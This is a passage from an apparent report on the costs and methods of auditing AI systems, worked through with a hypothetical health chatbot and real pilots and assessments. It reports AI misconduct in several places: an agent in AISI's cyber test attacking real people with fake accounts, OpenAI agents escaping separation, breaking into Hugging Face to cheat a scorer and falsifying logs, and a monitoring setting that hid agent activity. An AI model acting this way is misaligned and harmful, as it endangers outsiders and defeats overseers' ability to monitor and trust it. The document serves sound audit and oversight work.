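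OpenAI compared the method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the model's behaviour in real use. When the rate of a type of undesired behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were right about whether it rose or fell 92% of the time. Forecasts from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The method deserves some trust because its conversations came from the kind of use it was meant to predict and OpenAI checked the forecasts against real use. But predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting a rate, and a forecast that dangerous advice will become rarer doesn't show that it will fall below 1 conversation in 1,000.

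A test that replaces only the last reply also can't show how the user would have responded to the new model, because the next message in the log answers the old one. It could therefore miss advice that becomes dangerous over several turns. Past conversations can't cover uses that begin after the release. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, the identity of the original model still affected how test-like the conversation seemed.

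Outside auditors usually lack access to a company's conversations, so OpenAI also examined whether public ones could replace them. It took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of its models write new final replies. It then compared the rates of 19 kinds of undesired behaviour in these replies with estimates from at least about 200,000 private conversations per model. OpenAI cautions that older public conversations may not produce the same failures as current private ones, or may produce them at different rates.

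If the chatbot company kept its logs, the auditor could test each new version on recent conversations with real patients. This would cost less per trial than a simulation, because nobody would have to pay for a model to play the patient. The auditor should draw the conversations at random rather than let the company choose them. The company would also have to protect patients' privacy, for example by running the test on its own computers.

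### The price of realism

Replaying conversations is harder for agents that use software, because each action affects what the agent sees next. Testers can make the test more realistic by giving the agent live tools and internet access, but the agent may then harm people who never agreed to take part.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test of seven models in July 2026. AISI set the agents a problem on a simulated network but gave them access to the real internet so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real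 software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI acknowledged that several attempts came close to succeeding and that people's vigilance, not a technical barrier, had stopped them. Some of the test instructions were also wrong and led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the problem by permitted means. Having someone check that each task has a permitted solution would cost little compared with an incident like this.

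AISI stopped all related tests, reviewed every run and contacted the people and organisations affected. It is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI (2026) wrote in its follow-up that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A budget for a realistic test of agents should therefore include network controls, live monitoring and staff who can stop the test at any time.

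The incident also bears on the argument about staging costs. A public software site full of real people would be extremely expensive to fake, so a model that judged by cost should have concluded that the people were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It had reasoned the same way in the original incident. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This shows that even a capable model can mistake real people for part of a test, though the argument may still hold for a more careful one.

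Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. An auditor who discarded every such result could discard the most serious ones.

Some tests can be realistic without affecting outsiders. If the health chatbot could order medicines, the auditor could connect it to a copy of a pharmacy's ordering system that accepts orders but never sends them. The auditor would see what the chatbot tried to order, and no patient would receive the wrong medicine.

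### Comparing the simulation with a small real sample

A small sample from real use can show how far to trust a simulation, even if it is too small to test the claim itself. If 300 real conversations with the health chatbot contained no dangerous advice, the auditor could rule out only rates above about 1 in 100. But 300 conversations are enough to check how well the simulation predicts more common outcomes.

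Before looking at the real conversations, the auditor should write down what the simulation predicts and how large a difference between the simulated and real results would be acceptable. Useful measures for the chatbot include how often it asks about current medicines, how often it recommends a doctor, and how many messages a patient sends. The auditor then draws recent conversations at random from the logs, or recruits patients if the logs are missing or unreliable.

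Zhou and colleagues recommend that the sample include every subject area and both easy and hard tasks. They also advise using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to evaluate it. An auditor who used the same 300 conversations for both would probably overestimate how well the simulation predicts new conversations.

Suppose the chatbot fails to ask about medicines in 10% of simulated conversations but in 15% of the 300 real ones. The true rate in real use could plausibly be from 11% to 19%, or 1.1 to 1.9 times the simulated rate. If the simulation understates dangerous advice by the same factor, the auditor can allow for the top of that range by requiring a simulated rate below 1 in 1,900. That would take about 5,700 conversations without dangerous advice instead of 2,995, and the extra conversations would cost about $2,700 at the assumed $1 each.

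The calculation assumes that the simulation understates rare, dangerous mistakes by the same factor as common ones, and 300 conversations are too few to confirm this. As a partial check, the auditor can search complaint files for dangerous cases that patients reported and see whether the simulation includes anything similar.

| What the comparison shows | How far to rely on the simulation |
|---|---|
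| Results agree within the chosen limits for every group of patients | Use it for the main test |
| The simulation makes the chatbot look safer by a similar factor for every group | Use it with a stricter limit and more trials |
| It makes the chatbot look safer for some groups and more dangerous for others | Use it to look for faults, but estimate the overall rate from real conversations |
| Real patients raise problems that the simulation lacks | Add those problems, then compare again with new real conversations |

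The auditor should repeat the comparison when the chatbot or its users change substantially. If the company started accepting photographs of rashes, for example, the earlier sample would contain none, and the auditor would have no basis to trust simulated conversations about them.

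## Costing an experiment in real use

If the chatbot company kept no reliable logs and simulated patients turn out to be a poor substitute for real ones, the auditor has to test the chatbot on real patients. Unlike a simulation, this requires the auditor to recruit and pay participants, get an ethics board's approval, have experts supervise the chatbot, settle who is liable for injuries, and sometimes wait weeks to learn the outcomes. Some participants may also be harmed.

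### Four designs

A randomised trial uses chance to decide which people or tasks get the AI system, so a large difference in results between those with it and those without it is probably due to the system. This kind of trial suits comparative claims, such as that patients find the right treatment sooner with the chatbot than by searching the web, but the chatbot company makes no such claim.

In a silent run, the system works on real cases alongside human staff, but nobody acts on its answers. Nurses at a hospital might answer patients' messages as usual while the chatbot drafts replies that only the graders read. The hospital already pays the nurses, so most of the extra money is spent on connecting the chatbot to the message system, protecting the records and grading. Because patients respond to the nurse rather than the chatbot, a silent run tests single replies well but whole conversations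 badly, as does OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations.

A staged pilot serves real customers from the start. Experts check every decision at first and fewer as evidence builds up.

An auditor can also study a live platform from outside, through test accounts or the accounts of real users who agree to share what they see. Test accounts are cheap and give access to the version the public uses, but the auditor has to invent the questions, and the company may recognise the accounts. Real users' accounts contain questions that people actually asked, but the volunteers may not be typical users.

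| Design | Largest costs | Who could come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Participants' pay, supervision, a comparison group | Participants |
| Silent run | Connection to live systems, privacy, grading | Nobody from the advice, but records could leak |
| Staged pilot | Expert review of early cases, waiting | Customers, more so once checks loosen |
| Live platform, test accounts | Staff time, legal advice | Other users, if the accounts deal with them |
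| Live platform, real accounts | Recruitment, consent, privacy | Volunteers, if their data leak |

### Paying people to take part

Participants' pay depends on how scarce their skills are and how long the auditor needs them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they already worked on, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The programmers earned $150 an hour and took two hours per task on average, which implies total pay of about $74,000, or $300 a task.

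The researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, which would take one person three and a half weeks of full-time work even at playback speed.

In the trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted large time savings. Asking people how much a tool helps costs less than running a trial, but their answers can be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

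METR (2026) began a larger follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and cut the pay to $50 an hour. If those tasks also took two hours each, the lower rate saved about $160,000. But METR considers the result unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that AI probably helped most.

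METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause and the lower pay probably contributed. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher rates. An auditor planning a comparison should ask a few likely participants whether they would accept being assigned to either group, since the auditor can waste the whole budget on a trial that people avoid.

### A laboratory trial

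Laboratory experiments cost more because the auditor needs equipment, safety training and staff on site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners carry out laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people to use the internet with or without AI models. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, for hourly pay and a bonus at the end. An ethics board approved the plan, an independent statistician assigned the groups, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

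The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers was a senior author of the trial. That is about $12,400 per participant, or $84 per hour of attendance. METR argues that cost is less of a barrier than people assume, because two leading sets of biology test questions cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The comparison is fair only for a single use, because the same questions can be put to a new model for little more than the cost of computing, while a new trial needs new beginners.

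METR also says that most of the costs are fixed, and that adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are in place. This is true if participants can choose freely among models, as they did in this trial. But researchers would need a separate group for each model to measure how much each one helps.

The trial was also too small, because fewer people succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the main sequence of tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. That left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula for comparing two groups, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as took part. At the same average cost per person, the larger trial would cost almost $8 million, though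 the actual cost would be lower because the fixed costs wouldn't grow.

Pilot tests and expert advice had made the tasks seem easier than they were. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots to estimate the starting success rate. A pilot of 30 people would have cost a small fraction of $1.9 million and could have shown that far fewer than one in five would finish.

### How supervision gets cheaper in a staged pilot

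*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah let the company Nolla Health start a one-year pilot in which AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. Prices for patients start at $4.99 a month. The system can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, chosen from plans approved in advance, to adults without severe acne.

Physicians check the prescriptions in three stages, according to the company's description quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral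 to a human.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different details. It mentions one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly reviews of a sample in the third.

Neither account gives the cost of a review. At the $10 assumed earlier for a clinician's check, and with one prescription per patient, the company's version of the plan comes to:

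| Patients | Check | Cost per prescription | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Two physicians, before issue | $20 | $2,000 |
| 101 to 500 | One physician, afterwards | $10 | $4,000 |
| Each further 1,000 | 10% sample | $1 | $1,000 |

Supervision costs an average of $12 per prescription over the first 500 patients, but would average $1.55 over 10,000 patients. The first-stage checks would cost as much as four months of a patient's subscription, so a company could hardly afford them permanently at that price.

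The saving comes from checking fewer cases, not checking them more efficiently, and it shifts risk to patients. In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. In the second, a patient might use the wrong cream for a week before a physician notices. In the third, the sample would miss nine out of ten bad prescriptions, which physicians would see only if something else drew attention to them.

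To advance, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians and have no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. These conditions are a weak test. A system that physicians would agree with 90% of the time in the long run would still have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% in its first 100 cases. A system with a long-run rate of 96%, about what the company reports from earlier cases, would miss the target about 21% of the time.

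The absence of serious harm in the first stage is also little evidence of the AI's safety, because physicians approve everything the patients receive. Only the next 400 patients test the AI without that protection. If none of them were seriously harmed, the pilot could rule out only rates of serious harm above about 1 in 134. That may be enough for acne cream, but it wouldn't support the health chatbot's claim.

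The pilot isn't an independent audit either, because the company's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing it, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. An outside auditor could recheck a random sample of the physicians' reviews. At $10 per review, rechecking 100 would cost $1,000.

Other pilots in Utah use larger samples. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review its first 250 requests before the prescriptions are renewed and agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. A physician must then review the next 1,000 after renewal and agree on more than 99%. At $10 a review, this would cost $12,500. Doctronic's AI renews nearly 200 common medicines, and a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, Fortune (2026) reports. Each new category would add $2,500,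 so supervision costs more as the system is allowed to do more.

### Approval, liability and waiting

Approving an experiment takes time from people who may never bill the auditor. Practising physicians, dermatologists and state officials reviewed the acne pilot's design before it began. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also requires the company to submit its terms of service for review. The company must remove identifying details from individual patients' data before giving it to outside auditors.

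An approved pilot can also face later objections. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately and objected that nobody had consulted it. State officials refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was safe because a physician still reviewed every renewal.

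That answer covers only the first stage. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous. Reviewing a sample can be enough if mistakes are mild and come to light in other ways, but not if a single mistake could kill someone. An auditor can avoid some of these objections by involving likely critics while the design is still easy to change.

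A state's permission may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the acne system is a medical device that needs federal review. The budget should include legal advice on such questions, even if the system turns out not to need that review.

Nolla Health may not use its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for AI. But in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello says the courts have not yet worked out liability, mostly because nobody has asked them to. An insurer with few past cases has to guess at the risk, so an auditor should get an insurance quote early.

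An experiment in real use also takes time. The acne pilot's first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks, so the system needs at least 12 weeks to reach the cheapest stage. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage after about three months. At that point, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also said that the state had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages.

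### The price of the chatbot trial

For the health chatbot, suppose preparation takes 60 person-days, twice as many as for the simulation, because the auditor also has to obtain approvals, recruit patients and arrange supervision. Assume also that each conversation costs $15 to pay the participant and $10 for a clinician's review.

| Item | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 person-days of preparation | $1,000 a day | $60,000 |
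| 2,995 conversations with patients | $25 each | $74,875 |
| Total | | $134,875 |

This total is almost four times the $34,495 for the simulated test, and it excludes insurance and any compensation. Preparation accounts for 44% of it, compared with 87% for the simulated test, so an error in the price or number of conversations affects the total much more.

| Test | Simulated | In real use |
|---|---|---|
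| Below 1 in 1,000, no dangerous conversations allowed | $34,495 | $134,875 |
| Below 1 in 1,000, up to 12 allowed in 19,400 | About $59,100 | $545,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000, no dangerous conversations allowed | About $75,000 | $808,900 |

The $15 has to cover recruitment as well as payment. That might be enough for people with common complaints, but patients with a rare disease are harder to find. If they cost $100 each, the trial would cost $389,450. Having 300 patients hold ten conversations each wouldn't solve this because, as in a simulation, another conversation with the same patient provides less evidence than one with a new patient.

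The $10 review happens after the conversation, when the patient may already have acted on the advice. To prevent that, a clinician would have to approve every reply before the patient sees it. If a conversation has ten replies and each takes two minutes to check, the review costs $40 instead of $10 and the trial costs $224,725. The auditor should still count a reply the clinician blocks as dangerous, because the chatbot would have sent it to an ordinary user.

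A staged trial is a compromise. Clinicians could check every reply in the first 300 conversations, which would add $9,000. If they found nothing dangerous, the auditor could rule out a rate of dangerous conversations above about 1 in 100 and have clinicians review the remaining conversations on the same day. This would limit the risk but not remove it, because at a rate of 1 in 100 the remaining 2,695 conversations could still include about 27 dangerous ones.

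The auditor can reduce the danger further by ending the trial as soon as the chatbot fails. The plan for 2,995 conversations allows no dangerous ones, so the trial can end at the first. A chatbot with a rate of 1 dangerous conversation in 100 would fail after 100 conversations on average, at a cost of about $2,500 beyond the preparation. The larger plan is fairer to an honest company, but it exposes more people because the trial can't stop until the 13th dangerous conversation.

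### When the expense is justified

A trial in real use is worth its price when the result could change a decision and no cheaper test could settle the claim. If the simulated test finds 30 dangerous conversations in 2,995, the company has to fix the chatbot first, and a trial with patients would only confirm the problem. A trial makes most sense when the claim depends on what people do, such as whether patients leave out important symptoms or ignore a warning.

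How much is worth spending also depends on how many people will use the system. If the chatbot holds 300,000 conversations a day and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, it gives dangerous advice about 300 times a day. A hospital network deciding whether to recommend it could reasonably spend another $100,000 to find out whether the rate is that high. A clinic that expects 500 conversations a year probably couldn't justify that expense, and might do better to have a nurse read them all, which would cost $5,000 a year at $10 each.

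A smaller trial may be enough if it is used to check the simulation. If preparing 300 real conversations took 20 days, this trial would cost $27,500. With the simulated test, the total would be $61,995, less than half the cost of the full trial.

### When a trial is unethical or too slow

An auditor shouldn't run a trial that could seriously harm people if they could answer the question with a silent run or a simulation. For example, they shouldn't send patients with chest pain to an untested chatbot to see whether it tells them to call an ambulance. A trial can also be unethical because it is too small. With 300 conversations and no comparison with a simulation, the auditor would expose patients to risk with no chance of confirming a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

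Excluding dangerous cases makes a trial safer but limits what it can test. Legion's AI must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or severe side effects, so the pilot can test whether the AI recognises these cases but not whether it could handle them. If the chatbot's auditor excludes emergencies, the result won't cover the conversations in which bad advice could do the most harm. The auditor would have to test those in simulation and report the results separately.

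Participants' consent does not cover outsiders, who were the people at risk in AISI's cybersecurity test. When a system can send messages, spend money or change records, the auditor has to protect outsiders as well as participants.

An experiment in real use can be too slow for an urgent decision. At 100 patients a day, collecting 2,995 conversations takes a month, after weeks of recruitment and approval. A hospital that has to decide next week whether to switch off a chatbot after a complaint needs to read the logs and run a simulation instead, even if both are less convincing than an experiment.

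### When the model changes

A model update can make a trial's result out of date before the auditor publishes it. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the laboratory trial, and the researchers gave participants access to them, in one case four days before the trial ended. The result therefore describes a changing mixture of models. It appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

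METR's trials of programmers show how quickly a finding can become outdated. The first trial found that AI slowed programmers down, but METR later estimated that it made ten of the same people 18% faster, although the uncertainty range included no effect. METR believes that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. A company that still used the first result to choose which tools to buy could have made an expensive mistake.

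If the chatbot company releases a new version every month, a month-long trial will finish just as its result stops applying. The company could keep the old version in service until the trial ends, but it would then bear the cost of delay. Repeating the trial for every version would cost far more. Even if each repeat needed only ten days of preparation, twelve trials would cost $1,068,500 a year.

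A cheaper plan is to run one trial with patients, use it to check the simulation, and test each monthly version in simulation. The trial costs $134,875 and the year's simulated tests cost $116,940, for a total of $251,815. The auditor and the company should agree in advance on which changes require another trial with patients, such as a new underlying model or a feature that attracts different users. Each additional trial would add $84,875.

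When an AI system is updated, a staged pilot can return to closer supervision. If a new model sent the acne system back to the first stage, the physicians' reviews would cost another $6,000 at the assumed price, and the company would wait at least 12 more weeks before it could return to checking a sample. The wait could easily cost the company more than the reviews, which gives it a reason to understate the size of a change. The state or the auditor should therefore decide which changes require a return to closer supervision.

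## Costing an inspection on the company's premises

If the health chatbot's maker has kept its logs, an auditor can check the claim against past conversations without recruiting patients or putting anyone at risk. But the company has to let outsiders read private records, and its staff have to find and explain those records and protect the company's secrets.

### What an auditor gains by being there

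*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, divides the evidence available onsite into systems, staff and documents. An auditor can test the company's safety software, question the people who run it, and read incident reports, logs and internal policies. The auditor can also check each source against the others. If the chatbot company's policy requires a doctor to review every complaint within a day, the auditor can ask the doctor whether this happens, then look at the dates in the complaint file.

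Some faults are hard to find from outside. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this exposed several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing one setting could make the monitoring overlook an agent's activity. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

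An onsite auditor may also see models that the company has not released. Outsiders have mostly tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The chatbot company's claim concerns only the version that patients use, so its auditor would have little reason to ask for unreleased models.

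Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that remote auditors can also interview staff and request documents. Being onsite mainly makes it easier to ask follow-up questions, especially when the answers are sensitive. Employees may also say more in an informal conversation than in a formal interview, although some may be more guarded when they know an auditor is in the building.

An onsite visit can keep sensitive information safer than remote access, which often requires the company to send passwords or other credentials over the internet, where an attacker could steal them. Onsite, an auditor can work on the company's own computers in a guarded room and leave with only approved notes. But the auditor might overhear a conversation about an unrelated secret project, so the company has to weigh the two risks.

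### What each side spends

| Part of the cost | For the auditor | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Days onsite, preparation, writing the report | Finding records, giving interviews and demonstrations |
| Clearance | Waiting for approval | Vetting each visitor |
| Equipment | Little, if the company lends it | Guarded computers, a secure room, records of who opened what |
| Computing | Analysing the records | Any free use of its models |
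| Legal work | Negotiating access, publication and liability | The same, plus removing confidential details from documents |
| Secrets | Restrictions on later jobs | A leak, or a court order to disclose the findings |

Charnock and colleagues describe these costs but give no figures. They note that many of the arrangements resemble those for a new employee, so a company could start its estimate with what it spends to bring in a contractor who handles confidential data.

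Banks and courts already have arrangements for letting outsiders inspect confidential systems. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must provide a lockable room and a workstation for each inspector, who can read the bank's systems but not change them. In American patent cases, one side's experts may read the other side's source code on secured computers but may not take copies away.

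Legal review can be expensive because a company can't be sure that an auditor's findings will stay private. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. A company that expects a similar order will have lawyers read all its board minutes and incident reports before an auditor does. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on what happens if a court demands the auditor's records.

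Restrictions on auditors' later employment are a potential cost that is easy to overlook. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI auditors would protect the company's secrets and the auditor's independence, but few people have the necessary skills, and some would probably want higher pay to accept the restriction.

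Tests on live systems can also trigger false alarms or interrupt ordinary work. The chatbot's auditor can avoid this by reading stored conversations.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to exchange messages while OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then joined a break-in at Hugging Face that lasted several days, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

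Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved and why. They planned a two-day visit, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. In their first report to OpenAI, they raised questions about how the company had put the data together, so they returned on August 5 and 6 to get answers and run more experiments. In their second report, they said the data were incomplete. They returned again on August 15 and 16, when OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts, and published their findings on August 26.

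The extra visits tripled the time onsite but improved the result. The researchers had assumed that a word in the agents' messages meant a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If they had published after two days, the report would have contained that mistake and been based on a narrower set of transcripts.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. According to METR, the scope also excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. The findings therefore describe what the agents did, but can't show whether OpenAI responded well. The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before the company published it, and checking it was outside their scope.

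OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers have to trust METR on this because they can't see what was removed.

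METR also disclosed that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because its access would not depend on an invitation.

### What the computing cost

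The researchers had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted. Charnock and colleagues report 1.2 million message-board entries for the same investigation, so an auditor who charges by the message should first agree on what counts as a message.

Three people could not read all this in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. For instance, the program that sorted the messages so often confused attempts to trick the scorer with attempts to alter records that the researchers combined the two categories. The transcripts were also flawed, since in about 7% of them agents had falsified small parts of the record of what they did.

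METR estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $22,000 for each of the 18 person-days spent onsite. At an assumed $1,000 per person-day, the onsite labour would have cost $18,000, or about 4% of the combined cost of labour and credits.

The ratio overstates the role of computing because the researchers also worked elsewhere. If all three worked full time for the four weeks between their first arrival and publication, they spent 60 person-days. Computing then cost about $6,700 per person-day, still more than six times the assumed daily rate.

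The credits come to about $308 per transcript, though they also paid for experiments and for analysing the messages. An auditor shouldn't use the $10 assumed for reading a health conversation to estimate the cost of reading the records of agents that worked for days.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, under its standard policy, so it paid for its labour from its own funds. If METR valued the credits at the price customers pay, they may have cost OpenAI less than $400,000 to provide. An auditor who had to buy them would have spent as much on computing alone as Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire limited audit.

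Anyone planning a similar investigation should agree on a computing allowance before the first visit, including how quickly the auditor may use it. OpenAI gave the researchers unusually high rate limits for querying its models, and the analysis would have taken longer without them. The budget should also include pay for people to check what the AI agents report. If checking one transcript took half a day, checking 100 of the 1,300 would take 50 person-days and cost $50,000 at the assumed rate of $1,000 a day.

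### From short visits to embedded assessment

After the break-in, AI companies began to promise embedded assessments, in which outside assessors work onsite for longer and have access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting a review team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

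More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations soon signed an open letter on how to make such assessments credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

- Assessors are independent of the company, control what they write, and receive no reward that depends on their findings.
- Several organisations with different expertise take part.
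- Assessors can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only narrow and time-limited redactions.
- The company can't retaliate against them, and their funding continues even if their findings are unflattering.
- They get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The funding condition is hard to meet if the company pays, because it could decline to renew the contract. It is also hard to meet if assessors work unpaid, because a donor then has to cover every additional month.

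Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions for the company and the assessors to settle: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to come, what terms apply, what to publish and whom to tell about serious problems. The length of the stay affects the budget most directly. A fixed period makes costs predictable, but the assessors may have to stop just as they find something. A flexible period lets them finish, but the bill could keep growing unless the two sides set a maximum.

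Charnock and colleagues recommend a third option, continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Assessors would not have to relearn the company's systems on each visit, and could check whether fixes still worked after the systems changed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. Two resident AI assessors, at an assumed $1,000 a day each, would cost $500,000 for 250 working days, not including computing costs.

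Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's list covers four areas of work and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay can protect the public from attackers who read the report, but assessors may have to return to check the repair. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. It warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

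On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Team | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | 6 people | 4 months |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Not given | 6 weeks |
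| METR | Harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | Not given | Not given |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not given | Not given |

The figures for Apollo Research come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six people work full time, the four months come to about 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. At the assumed $1,000 a day, their labour would cost about $500,000. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives a start in early December but no team size. Each full-time member would add 30 person-days, or $30,000. The entries for METR and Goodfire are based on OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR's entry covers only the first of two assessments that OpenAI intends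 to conduct with METR.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing, onsite devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce gives no dollar amounts for these. OpenAI must approve each team member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

### How much restricted access is worth

The companies restrict access mainly because assessors could leak trade secrets or information that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a company's internal messages mix discussions of safety with personal information and business strategy, so it is hard to show assessors only the safety discussions. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

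Critics say the November agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem really able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

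These terms also make interviews less useful as evidence, because Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The budget should therefore allow for the several days it might take to find in the records what an employee said in an hour's interview.

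Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and calls the pilot a first step, with a broader assessment planned for early 2027. It will report which requests for more access OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

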